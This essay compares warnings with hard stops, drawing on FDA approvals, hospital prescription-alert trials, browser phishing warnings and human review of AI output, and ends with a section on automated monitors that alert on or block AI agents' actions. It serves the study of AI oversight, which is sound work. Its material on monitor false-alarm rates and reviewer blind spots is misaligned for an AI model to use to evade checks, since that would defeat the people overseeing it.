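Unlike a drug, a frontier AI model probably wouldn't be worth selling after a delay of 700 days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a hold as long as the FDA's median would last through several generations of models. AI executives would have much more reason than drug executives to resist a hold, or to apply early with weak evidence.

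The FDA also has an agreed way to measure whether a drug works. A controlled trial has a known risk of passing a useless drug, so Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat could calculate a better level of risk. No test of an AI model has a reliable figure for the risk that a dangerous model will pass.

Their method also weighs harms against benefits for people with the same disease. Patients with pancreatic cancer might reasonably accept a high risk that a drug is useless, because they will die without an effective one. An AI release can harm people who never use the model, so a threshold that suited the model's users would be too lenient for everyone else.

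Wrong decisions about a post or a company's voting rules are usually minor and easy to correct. Approving an unsafe drug can kill people, but the FDA can withdraw the drug once doctors notice the harm, whereas nobody can withdraw an AI model once its weights are public.

Finally, FDA officials don't earn a share of a drug's sales, whereas an AI company's executives gain from a launch. This makes the executives more like directors facing a shareholder proposal that would reduce their own power. The high rates at which the FDA follows advice may be a fair guide to what executives will do when they already share their advisers' concerns, but the shareholder record is probably a better one when they have promised investors a launch and a tester asks them to cancel it.

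## Experiments that compared a warning with a hard stop

The records of drug committees, Meta's Oversight Board and shareholder votes show how often decision-makers follow advice, but not what the same people would have done if the adviser had the power to stop them. Hospitals have come closer to testing this, because their software can warn one doctor about a prescription and block the same prescription for another. Security researchers have made similar comparisons with web browsers.

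A 2018 review of research on hard stops by Powers and colleagues defined the three main kinds of alert in medical software, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. A passive alert displays information without interrupting the doctor. A soft stop interrupts the doctor, who can proceed after acknowledging it and giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the order or allows it only if a third party agrees.

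### A nearly hard stop in Philadelphia

Warfarin thins the blood, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, tested a way to stop doctors from prescribing the two together. Starting in August 2006, they randomly divided 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals into two groups.

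If a clinician in the first group ordered the combination, she saw a pop-up message that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, she could get round the block by entering the prevention of a particular type of pneumonia as the reason for the prescription, or by phoning the pharmacist. Clinicians in the control group could place the order as usual, and a pharmacist then phoned to warn them.

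Clinicians who faced the block gave up the order after 111 of 194 alerts (57 percent), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5 percent) in the control group.

But four patients in the first group waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the patients were harmed, but the university's ethics board ended the trial about a month early, according to Penn Medicine. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block was so obviously better that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical.

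If the first group had heeded its alerts only as often as the control group, it would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders. The block therefore stopped about 85 more prescriptions and caused four important delays, or one for every 21 prescriptions. It did more good than harm only if a delay was less than 21 times as bad as an average prescription of the two drugs together. Four delays are too few to make that figure precise, and the balance of good and harm also depends on the patient. In an editorial about the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital pointed out that the antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections. He thought these patients risked more from the wait than from the combination.

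Strom suspected that the clinicians had been distracted and never phoned the pharmacist. If a busy doctor did nothing further, a patient in the control group got both drugs, while a patient in the first group went without the new one. This difference in the default probably explains much of the block's success as well as the delays. A hospital could keep the block and have the software notify the pharmacist automatically. The Philadelphia hospitals instead went back to phone calls from pharmacists. About 300 patients a year there still received both drugs, sometimes for good reasons.

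The researchers' counting method may exaggerate the effect. They treated an alert as heeded if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, so a clinician who got the pharmacist's approval after fifteen minutes counted as having complied. A pharmacist's warning call might also have taken longer than ten minutes to change an order.

Strom's team ran a second trial at around the same time, on warfarin and a group of common painkillers that includes ibuprofen. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared a passive alert with one that clinicians had to answer. They had to give a "reason for override", according to the trial's registry entry, published by Veeva. The 1,963 clinicians dropped the order after 28 percent of the passive alerts and 25 percent of the alerts that required an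 answer, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the first trial, the system accepted only one reason for continuing, and a clinician with any other reason had to phone someone. In the second, a clinician could continue by giving a reason. This difference suggests that clinicians changed what they did because continuing was difficult, not because they had to explain themselves. The comparison isn't conclusive, because clinicians may have considered the painkillers less dangerous than the antibiotic.

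### Other hospitals

Powers and colleagues found 32 studies of hard stops. Doctors' care and patients' outcomes each improved in at least 79 percent of the studies that measured them. Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops directly. Three favoured hard stops, and the fourth, on renewing orders to restrain patients, found no difference. None of the four compared how often each kind of alert led to harm. A hospital that measured only compliance would have judged the Philadelphia block a success.

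*Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York hospital where doctors were testing patients for *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea, even when laxatives might have caused the symptom. The hospital first introduced a soft stop, and for six months a physician contacted everyone who ignored it. The reported infection rate did not improve. It fell after the hospital introduced a hard stop that blocked the test for any patient on laxatives.

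This result seems to strongly support the hard stop, since even a personal call after each ignored warning had not been enough, although the hospital made the two changes one after the other and something else may have changed in between. Blocking tests also lowers the number of infections a hospital finds, whether or not patients are healthier. Some patients on laxatives do have the infection, and the hard stop could delay their diagnosis.

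A block may also reach people who never see the warning. A Canadian province used pop-up alerts and automatic cancellation to reduce unnecessary blood tests for infections. *Reducing inappropriate infectious disease serology tests through the use of decision support* reports that cancellation prevented 5.3 percent of the targeted tests and alerts prevented 1.4 percent. Much of the difference probably arose because many community doctors ordered tests on paper, where no pop-up could appear.

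### Interrupting without blocking

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that varied whether a warning interrupted clinicians but always let them ignore it. A statistical model identified neurology patients with at least a 2 percent risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. In about half of 596 visits, a pop-up window suggested that the clinician assess the patient's risk. In the rest, the patient's record displayed only a short notice, and the clinician could open the same window by moving the cursor over the notice.

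Clinicians chose to assess the patient in 42 percent of visits with a pop-up and 4 percent of those without one. The content was the same and nobody forced them, so the difference came from the interruption. But of the 121 visits in which clinicians responded to the pop-up by agreeing to do an assessment, only 63 led to a recorded one. Some clinicians may have done the assessment without recording it, while others may have agreed only to close the window. Counting only recorded assessments, the rates were 22 percent with the pop-up and 4 percent without it.

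Another hospital system tested an alert about antibiotics for sinus infections, first running it silently and then letting it interrupt prescribers. The share of patients who got the best treatment rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*. Prescribers took a median of seven seconds to respond. This was a before-and-after comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the Vanderbilt trial.

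Interruption had a large effect in these two cases, while requiring an answer had none in Strom's painkiller trial. This may be because a neurologist might not have thought about suicide at all, so a reminder gives her something new to consider. A doctor who prescribes a painkiller with warfarin has often already decided that the patient needs both, so she may need a better argument, or someone able to stop her, before she changes her mind.

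### Browser warnings

*You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) tested browser warnings about phishing, the use of fake websites to steal passwords and other personal information. The researchers asked 60 people to buy cheap items from Amazon and eBay in what the participants believed was a study of shopping. After each purchase, the researchers emailed them a fake message about their order. Those who clicked the link reached an imitation of the shop's login page, and most of them saw one of three browser warnings.

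One version of Internet Explorer's warning was a small box that gave no advice and could take five seconds to appear. If a participant was already typing, her keystrokes dismissed it. Nine of the ten people in the group given this warning entered their details, the same number as in a group of ten who got no warning. Internet Explorer also had a warning that filled the screen and offered a choice between leaving and continuing. Nine of the 19 people who saw this version ignored it. Firefox's warning also interrupted people and let them continue, but all 20 who saw it left the site.

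Of all participants who were interrupted by a warning, 79 percent heeded it. Interruption alone can't explain why Firefox did so much better than Internet Explorer, and neither browser blocked anyone. Half of the people who saw Internet Explorer's full-screen warning thought they had seen it before, probably because it resembled a common and less serious message. People also understood Firefox's warning better. But the researchers did not assign browsers at random, so Firefox users may have been more careful to begin with.

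One participant took the option to continue as a sign that the danger was small: "I figured it couldn't be that bad." People may likewise take a company's block less seriously if they can override it. Two others closed the warning without reading it, tried the link again several times and concluded that the website was broken. They were still safe because closing the window kept them off the site.

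The next table compares the share of people who heeded each version in the randomized trials and the browser experiment.

| Decision | First version | Second version | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin with an antibiotic (Strom and colleagues) | Pharmacist's call, 13.5% | Nearly hard stop, 57% | Force and the default |
| Warfarin with painkillers (Strom and colleagues) | Passive alert, 28% | Alert requiring an answer, 25% | A required reason |
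| Suicide screening (Walsh and colleagues) | Notice in the record, 4% | Pop-up, 42% | Interruption |
| Fake websites (Egelman and colleagues) | Internet Explorer's small box, 10% | Internet Explorer's full-screen warning, 53% | Interruption and clearer choices |
| Fake websites (Egelman and colleagues) | Internet Explorer's full-screen warning, 53% | Firefox's warning, 100% | Design and familiarity |

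People may behave differently in a laboratory than at home, so *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data on more than 25 million warnings that ordinary users of Firefox and Chrome saw in the spring and early summer of 2013. The warnings were about phishing, malicious software, and websites whose identity the browser could not verify. When a browser cannot verify a site, an attacker may be impersonating it, but often its owner has only set it up badly.

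| Warning | Clicks to continue in Firefox | Firefox users who continued | Clicks to continue in Chrome | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 1 | 7% | 2 | 23% |
| Phishing | 1 | 9% | 2 | 18% |
| Unverified website | 3 | 33% | 1 | 70% |

Chrome users continued more often past the first two warnings, even though doing so took an extra click, which suggests that inconvenience alone was not enough to deter people. Among Firefox users who made the first two clicks past a warning about an unverified site, 84 percent also made the third. A few extra clicks are evidently a much weaker deterrent than the phone call in Philadelphia.

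The accuracy of the warnings probably mattered more. Nearly all the warnings about malicious software and phishing were correct, while many of those about unverified sites were false alarms. Firefox could also save a user's decision to trust a site, so the user did not see the same warning on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one unverified site and visits another nine times. Chrome would record nine decisions to continue out of ten warnings, but Firefox, after saving the first decision to continue, would record one out of two.

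Chrome also blocked access completely when it could not verify certain important sites, such as PayPal. A fifth of its messages about unverified sites gave the user no way to continue, compared with 1 percent of Firefox's. Akhawe and Felt left these blocks out of the comparison and estimated that they might account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. In any organisation that blocks its most serious cases and only warns about the rest, people could likewise appear to heed fewer warnings, because the ones they were most likely to heed had become blocks.

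Browsers have changed a good deal since 2013, so the percentages are out of date.

### Why people stop reading

People become habituated to a warning when they see it so often that they stop paying attention. Egelman and colleagues found that participants who recognised a warning were less likely to read it fully and more likely to ignore it.

Powers and colleagues reported that hospital software raises an alert on 6 to 8 percent of orders, and that clinicians immediately dismiss up to 95 percent of alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can lead doctors to override alerts automatically and so miss the ones that could prevent harm.

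Alert fatigue has at least two possible causes, which Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) set out to test separately in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. A doctor may have too much work to consider each alert properly, or she may become less sensitive to an alert because she has seen it many times. An overloaded doctor needs fewer alerts of every kind, while one who has grown used to a particular alert might notice it again if it looked different.

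A high override rate doesn't prove that people are dismissing warnings without thinking. In a study of gene-based alerts about painkillers, doctors became more likely to override with each additional alert. But the software also raised alerts on refills, and many patients had already taken the drug without trouble. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* suggests letting doctors silence a repeated alert for a year.

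Removing weak alerts can make the remaining ones more effective. In a randomized trial in nine intensive care units, the software warned only about high-risk drug combinations. Patients received 12 percent fewer of those combinations, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. The hospitals achieved this without blocking any additional prescriptions.

### Reasons and workarounds

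One compromise is to let people override a stop if they give a reason. The person closest to the case can still act in an emergency, and the organisation gets a record of why she did. Strom's painkiller trial suggests that this doesn't help much, but a large hospital in Shanghai has had more success with it.

An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai uses software that sorts faulty prescriptions into three levels. A reminder lets the doctor carry on, a warning requires her to revise the prescription or give a reason, and the mandatory level requires her to revise it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues analysed 123,914 flagged prescriptions from 2024 in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026). The system stopped 1 percent of prescriptions flagged at the reminder level, 54 percent at the warning level and 97 percent at the mandatory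 level.

The hospital used the levels for different kinds of error, so these figures don't measure the effect of the levels alone. Doctors accepted the alert on 68 percent of prescriptions with a wrong dose or frequency, but on fewer than 2 percent of those where the drug did not suit the diagnosis. One nasal spray accounted for at least 11,000 of the 37,000 prescriptions stopped at the warning level, after pharmacists revised the rule on children's doses. Correcting a dose takes a few seconds and the child still gets the spray, whereas accepting that a drug is wrong for the diagnosis means giving up the treatment.

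Once a doctor had written down a reason, the prescription went ahead 97 percent of the time. Pharmacists who were online were supposed to check the reasons, but they reviewed only about 1 percent of all flagged prescriptions. If a pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds, the software let the prescription through. Even when a pharmacist refused, the doctor could reject the refusal and give another reason. Doctors did this 60 times, and 58 of those prescriptions went ahead. The requirement may have made some doctors reconsider before typing anything, but it gave the pharmacists very little real authority.

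A menu of reasons can also let people continue without explaining much. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert in which doctors who declined the suggested treatment for high blood pressure could choose the reason "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". This is a sensible reason, and a colleague could check whether the doctor repeated the measurement. But doctors could also choose "other" and leave the comment blank. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* sets out the plan for a trial of alerts that require doctors to justify risky opioid prescriptions, which may provide better evidence.

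People also work around hard stops. In Powers and colleagues' review, three of the ten studies of users' reactions found that staff accepted hard stops poorly. In one hospital, a form for cancer patients would not let doctors continue until they recorded the purpose of chemotherapy. Doctors avoided the form, and the purpose was recorded no more often than before. Elsewhere, staff seem to have entered false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. A false entry can be worse than an ignored warning, because the next person to read the record may rely on it.

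Staff were more willing to accept hard stops when they had helped design them, when the hospital responded quickly to complaints, or when the stops were rare. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) likewise recommends involving doctors and pharmacists in decisions about them. Strom wanted hospitals to reserve hard stops for cases where no exception would be justified, such as prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

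### What carries over to AI

Some decisions about AI systems are quick, repetitive and made by one person at a screen, such as a programmer deciding whether an agent can delete a folder or a researcher deciding whether to continue a test after an alert. These decisions are similar enough to prescribing for the hospital evidence to be useful. The approval fatigue among Claude Code's users is a form of habituation.

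A company could block the few actions for which its alarms are nearly always right and a mistake would be serious, and interrupt people only for actions that need their judgment. It should also decide who will deal with a blocked action. If a monitor stops an agent from installing an urgent security fix on a Friday evening, the fix could wait until Monday because everyone assumes someone else has released it. An automatic message to a named engineer would reduce that risk, provided the monitor did not send her hundreds of others.

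The hospital trials also show that a company should measure the harm from blocking as well as the number of actions blocked. In Philadelphia, the researchers learned about the delays because the ethics board had insisted on monitoring for harm. An AI company could check a random sample of blocked actions each week, count how many were harmless, and measure how long the blocks delayed work. It could also look for signs that staff or the agents had found another way to do the same thing.

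Decisions by a company's leadership are too different for these results to apply, so the 57 percent in Philadelphia is no basis for estimating how often executives would give up a release. A chief executive who approves a few major releases a year has little chance to get used to dismissing warnings, and an interruption adds nothing if she has already spent a week discussing the warning. She can also have her staff write a convincing reason for an override. OpenAI's leadership appoints its safety advisers and can change the framework they apply, whereas doctors in the trials couldn't replace the pharmacist or rewrite the software.

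## How well human reviewers use the power to reject an AI's output

The hospital software in those trials checked decisions doctors had already made. Many workplaces now reverse this order, with an AI system proposing something and a person deciding whether to accept it. A programmer can refuse to run an agent's command, and a radiologist can overrule a program that finds no cancer. This veto is useful only if most of the outputs they reject are wrong and most of those they accept are right.

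### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system with a button or something similar. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

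The overseer is also supposed to stay aware of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but that summer the EU postponed them through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The European standards bodies have missed two deadlines for the technical standards meant to help developers comply. By October they had published one standard, on quality management.

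Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do but sets no minimum for how many errors she must catch. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) criticize rules of this kind for barely addressing whether people can realistically do what the rules require at each decision. Recent experiments provide some evidence of whether they can.

### Programmers supervising a coding agent

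Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that failed the task's checks in two, and wrong code that passed the checks in the other two. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. For 79 percent of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

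In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, but often what they did could not have exposed the defect. In one task, a billing program was supposed to subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In 35, they produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

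The 39 percent depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75 percent of the billing defects but only 8 percent of those in the hardest task. At least one participant also said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects, and beginners fixed 17 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so delegating work to them doesn't seem to teach people how to check it.

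Programmers also have to approve what an agent does while it writes the code. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished program. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. Perhaps the heaviest users hear about more incidents and have more requests to approve. The sample was not representative, and respondents may have described their habits too favorably.

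Preventing a bad action may be easier than getting a person to catch it. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. The agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was visible. Reviewing a plan has its own risk because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, experienced developers sometimes assume that the agent will follow it.

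### Doctors who are given a wrong answer

Training people to be sceptical of AI does not fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

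The doctors who received flawed advice scored 73.3 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case they affected. Using the advice was optional, and about 70 percent of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

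Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) found an even larger effect in an earlier study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
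|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the AI was simulated and that the figures can't be applied directly to practice. A real product would probably make fewer errors, which might leave radiologists less alert to them.

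A wrong suggestion may also change how people search an image. In another mammography study, readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent to 39 percent when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. A reviewer who has stopped searching has no evidence to weigh against the AI's answer, so the power to reject it is of little use.

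The harm from AI assistance can be much smaller. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists' accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6 percent. But the AI displayed a wrong answer only 120 times. In 12 of those cases, or a tenth, pathologists' accuracy fell because they adopted the wrong answer. The overall figure is therefore low in large part because the AI was usually right, and also because of the pathologists' judgment.

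### Rejecting the right answer

Reviewers can also do harm by vetoing good advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical literature and cites what it finds. The physician could then keep or change her answer.

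CORA's advice raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent. But the study's counts imply that CORA itself was right 87.5 percent of the time, so the physicians would have done better still if they had accepted all of its answers.

| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer was right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer was wrong | 67 | 61 |

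The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, and a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right. At those rates, their review would have raised accuracy above CORA's own only if CORA had been wrong in more than about 24 percent of cases. It was wrong in 12.5 percent. As a model improves, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more right answers that they could reject by mistake.

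Other trials show a similar pattern. In a 2024 trial, physicians with access to a language model scored 76 percent on written cases, and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which doctors made better diagnoses when working with AI but didn't reliably outperform the AI alone.

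Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the people alone were worse. A plausible reason is that someone who is worse than the AI at a task will often also be worse at telling when the AI is wrong.

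However, accuracy weights all mistakes equally. In the CORA study, the physicians' review still did more good than harm if accepting a wrong answer was more than about 2.2 times as bad as rejecting a right one. For a coding agent, the ratio may be in the thousands. Refusing a harmless command delays work by a minute or two, while approving one that deletes a customer database could set it back by weeks. A human veto is therefore easier to justify for destructive actions than for ordinary answers.

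### Staff who overrode a faulty score

The best evidence that reviewers can use a veto well comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scored the risk to the children in each case from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff had seen with the scores they should have seen.

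Staff did use the program, investigating more of the high-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones after it arrived, but they didn't follow it blindly. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30 percent of the rest. They had evidently picked out families who needed help, because after visiting the families, social workers offered services in more than half of the underrated cases they had investigated, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

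Staff were less successful when the score was too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the cases that the program rated most dangerous. They investigated 66 percent of all the cases with this label and 57 percent of those that the fault had mislabelled. The lower figure shows that they recognised some of the mistakes.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. The staff heard the call and had time to look up the family's records, which contained correct information even when the program had miscounted it. They had also learned the job before the program existed. The physicians in the CORA study had only the written question and whatever they remembered, so they had much less information to check the model's answer against.

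The last of these advantages may disappear, because someone hired after the program arrived might never learn to judge a case without a score. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation weakens the skills that oversight depends on, so an organisation that wants good reviewers in five years may have to make its reviewers do some of the work themselves.

The study is also limited because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones and it looked only at past decisions. But it examined trained people making real decisions about children, which few laboratory experiments can do.

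### Who gets the blame

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidelines from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having somebody click "approve". Others give an official discretion over the final decision or require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that the evidence doesn't support any of these approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and their overrides often make decisions worse. American judges, for example, have frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

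Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight also do harm by making faulty systems look safe enough to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of the tool's known problems. Green objects that the court gave judges conflicting guidance, because it praised such scores as reliable but also warned that they might be biased. He doubts that judges' discretion would correct the tool's errors.

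The rules also shift responsibility to the person with the least power. Suppose a welfare agency buys a program that wrongly flags one claim in ten as fraud, and gives each clerk 300 flagged claims a day to confirm. When a family loses its benefits by mistake, the record shows that a clerk approved it. The managers who chose the program and set the workload can say that a human made the final decision.

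The argument for keeping human reviewers is that removing them would not fix the AI system's errors. If nobody in Allegheny County had been able to overrule the faulty child-welfare scores, some children in danger would have gone without an investigation. Even the programmers who missed most of the silent defects fixed 28 of them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several AI agents for computer tasks that performed better with a person involved than on their own. A reviewer may also notice a kind of failure that no one thought to test for.

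Green doesn't propose getting rid of reviewers either. He wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval before it starts. The burden of proof belongs with the agency, because an untested reviewer shouldn't count as a safeguard. An agency can test its reviewers with a sample of cases to which it already knows the answers.

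### What makes a review a real check

A reviewer who must approve 600 outputs in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each if they take no breaks. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they recognised a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that slower work would have caught more defects. But at 10.8 minutes each, a person can handle about 44 tasks a day, so 600 tasks would take more than 13 people.

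Many requests, such as one to read a harmless file, need little review time. A company with 600 outputs to review could approve those automatically and save its reviewers for the 40 or so outputs that could do the most damage. If it asked them to glance at all 600 instead, it would record 600 human approvals for outputs that its reviewers had barely checked.

Giving reviewers more time doesn't remove automation bias. In the experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in about 7 percent of assessments, with or without time pressure. Time pressure did make the resulting errors larger.

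The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the system she is checking. The hotline staff had the call and the family's records. The programmers had a full list of requirements and could run their own examples, but some relied on the supplied checks or on tests the agent had written. Citations can seem like independent evidence even though the AI chooses them. When CORA was wrong and physicians had first answered correctly, they kept their answers in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

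Those physicians had committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. Judging first is a common remedy for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and it at least shows reviewers when they disagree with the AI. But it evidently wasn't enough to make the physicians trust their own answers. It also means doing the work twice, which would defeat the purpose of a coding agent. Reviewers could instead write down beforehand what a correct result must do, which takes less work. A programmer who had noted that a full refund should bring the balance to zero would have had the right test ready before she saw the agent's plausible code.

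Organisations can measure how well reviewers use their veto by planting errors. Airports similarly test luggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A company could slip 50 known defects into a reviewer's queue over several weeks. If she caught 20, her true catch rate would probably be between 26 and 54 percent, which is a rough estimate but much better than assuming she catches everything. The company should also include known good outputs, since a reviewer could catch every defect by rejecting everything. It would also have to make sure that a planted error can't do any harm if she approves it.

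Planted errors may keep people alert too. In the programming experiment, participants saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the other three. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, though practice may explain some of the improvement. The effect of a single failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so frequent reminders are worth testing but not yet proven to work.

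Finally, the reviewer must be able to reject an output without suffering for it. If she has to write a paragraph for every refusal and nothing for an approval, or if her manager counts how many outputs she clears in an hour, she will learn to approve. The hotline staff needed a supervisor's consent to dismiss the highest-scoring cases but still dismissed about a third of them, so a modest obstacle doesn't always prevent overrides. Holding reviewers accountable for the quality of their decisions may help, since De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. A company could ask reviewers to explain a random sample of both approvals and refusals, and avoid penalising reasonable refusals that turn out to be mistaken.

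## Automated monitors that alert and monitors that block

A company whose agents take thousands of actions an hour can't have a person carefully judge each one, so it leaves most of the checking to programs. Some of these monitors only alert, logging a suspicious action or notifying somebody while the action goes ahead. Others block, holding an action until they have checked it and stopping it if it fails the check.

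An alerting monitor and a blocking monitor may use the same detector and make the same mistakes, but their effects differ. Suppose an agent working overnight is about to delete a customer database. The alerting monitor sends a message that an engineer reads at nine the next morning, after the data are gone. The blocking monitor keeps the database intact until she arrives. But if the database was an old copy that she had told the agent to delete, the alert takes her a minute to read, while the block loses a night's work.

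### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor detects 90 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the harmless ones, so it flags 9 harmful actions and about 5,000 harmless ones. If *p* is again the chance of harm, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

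*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

or about 0.18 percent. Only one alert in 557 is real, although the monitor is wrong about just one harmless action in 200.

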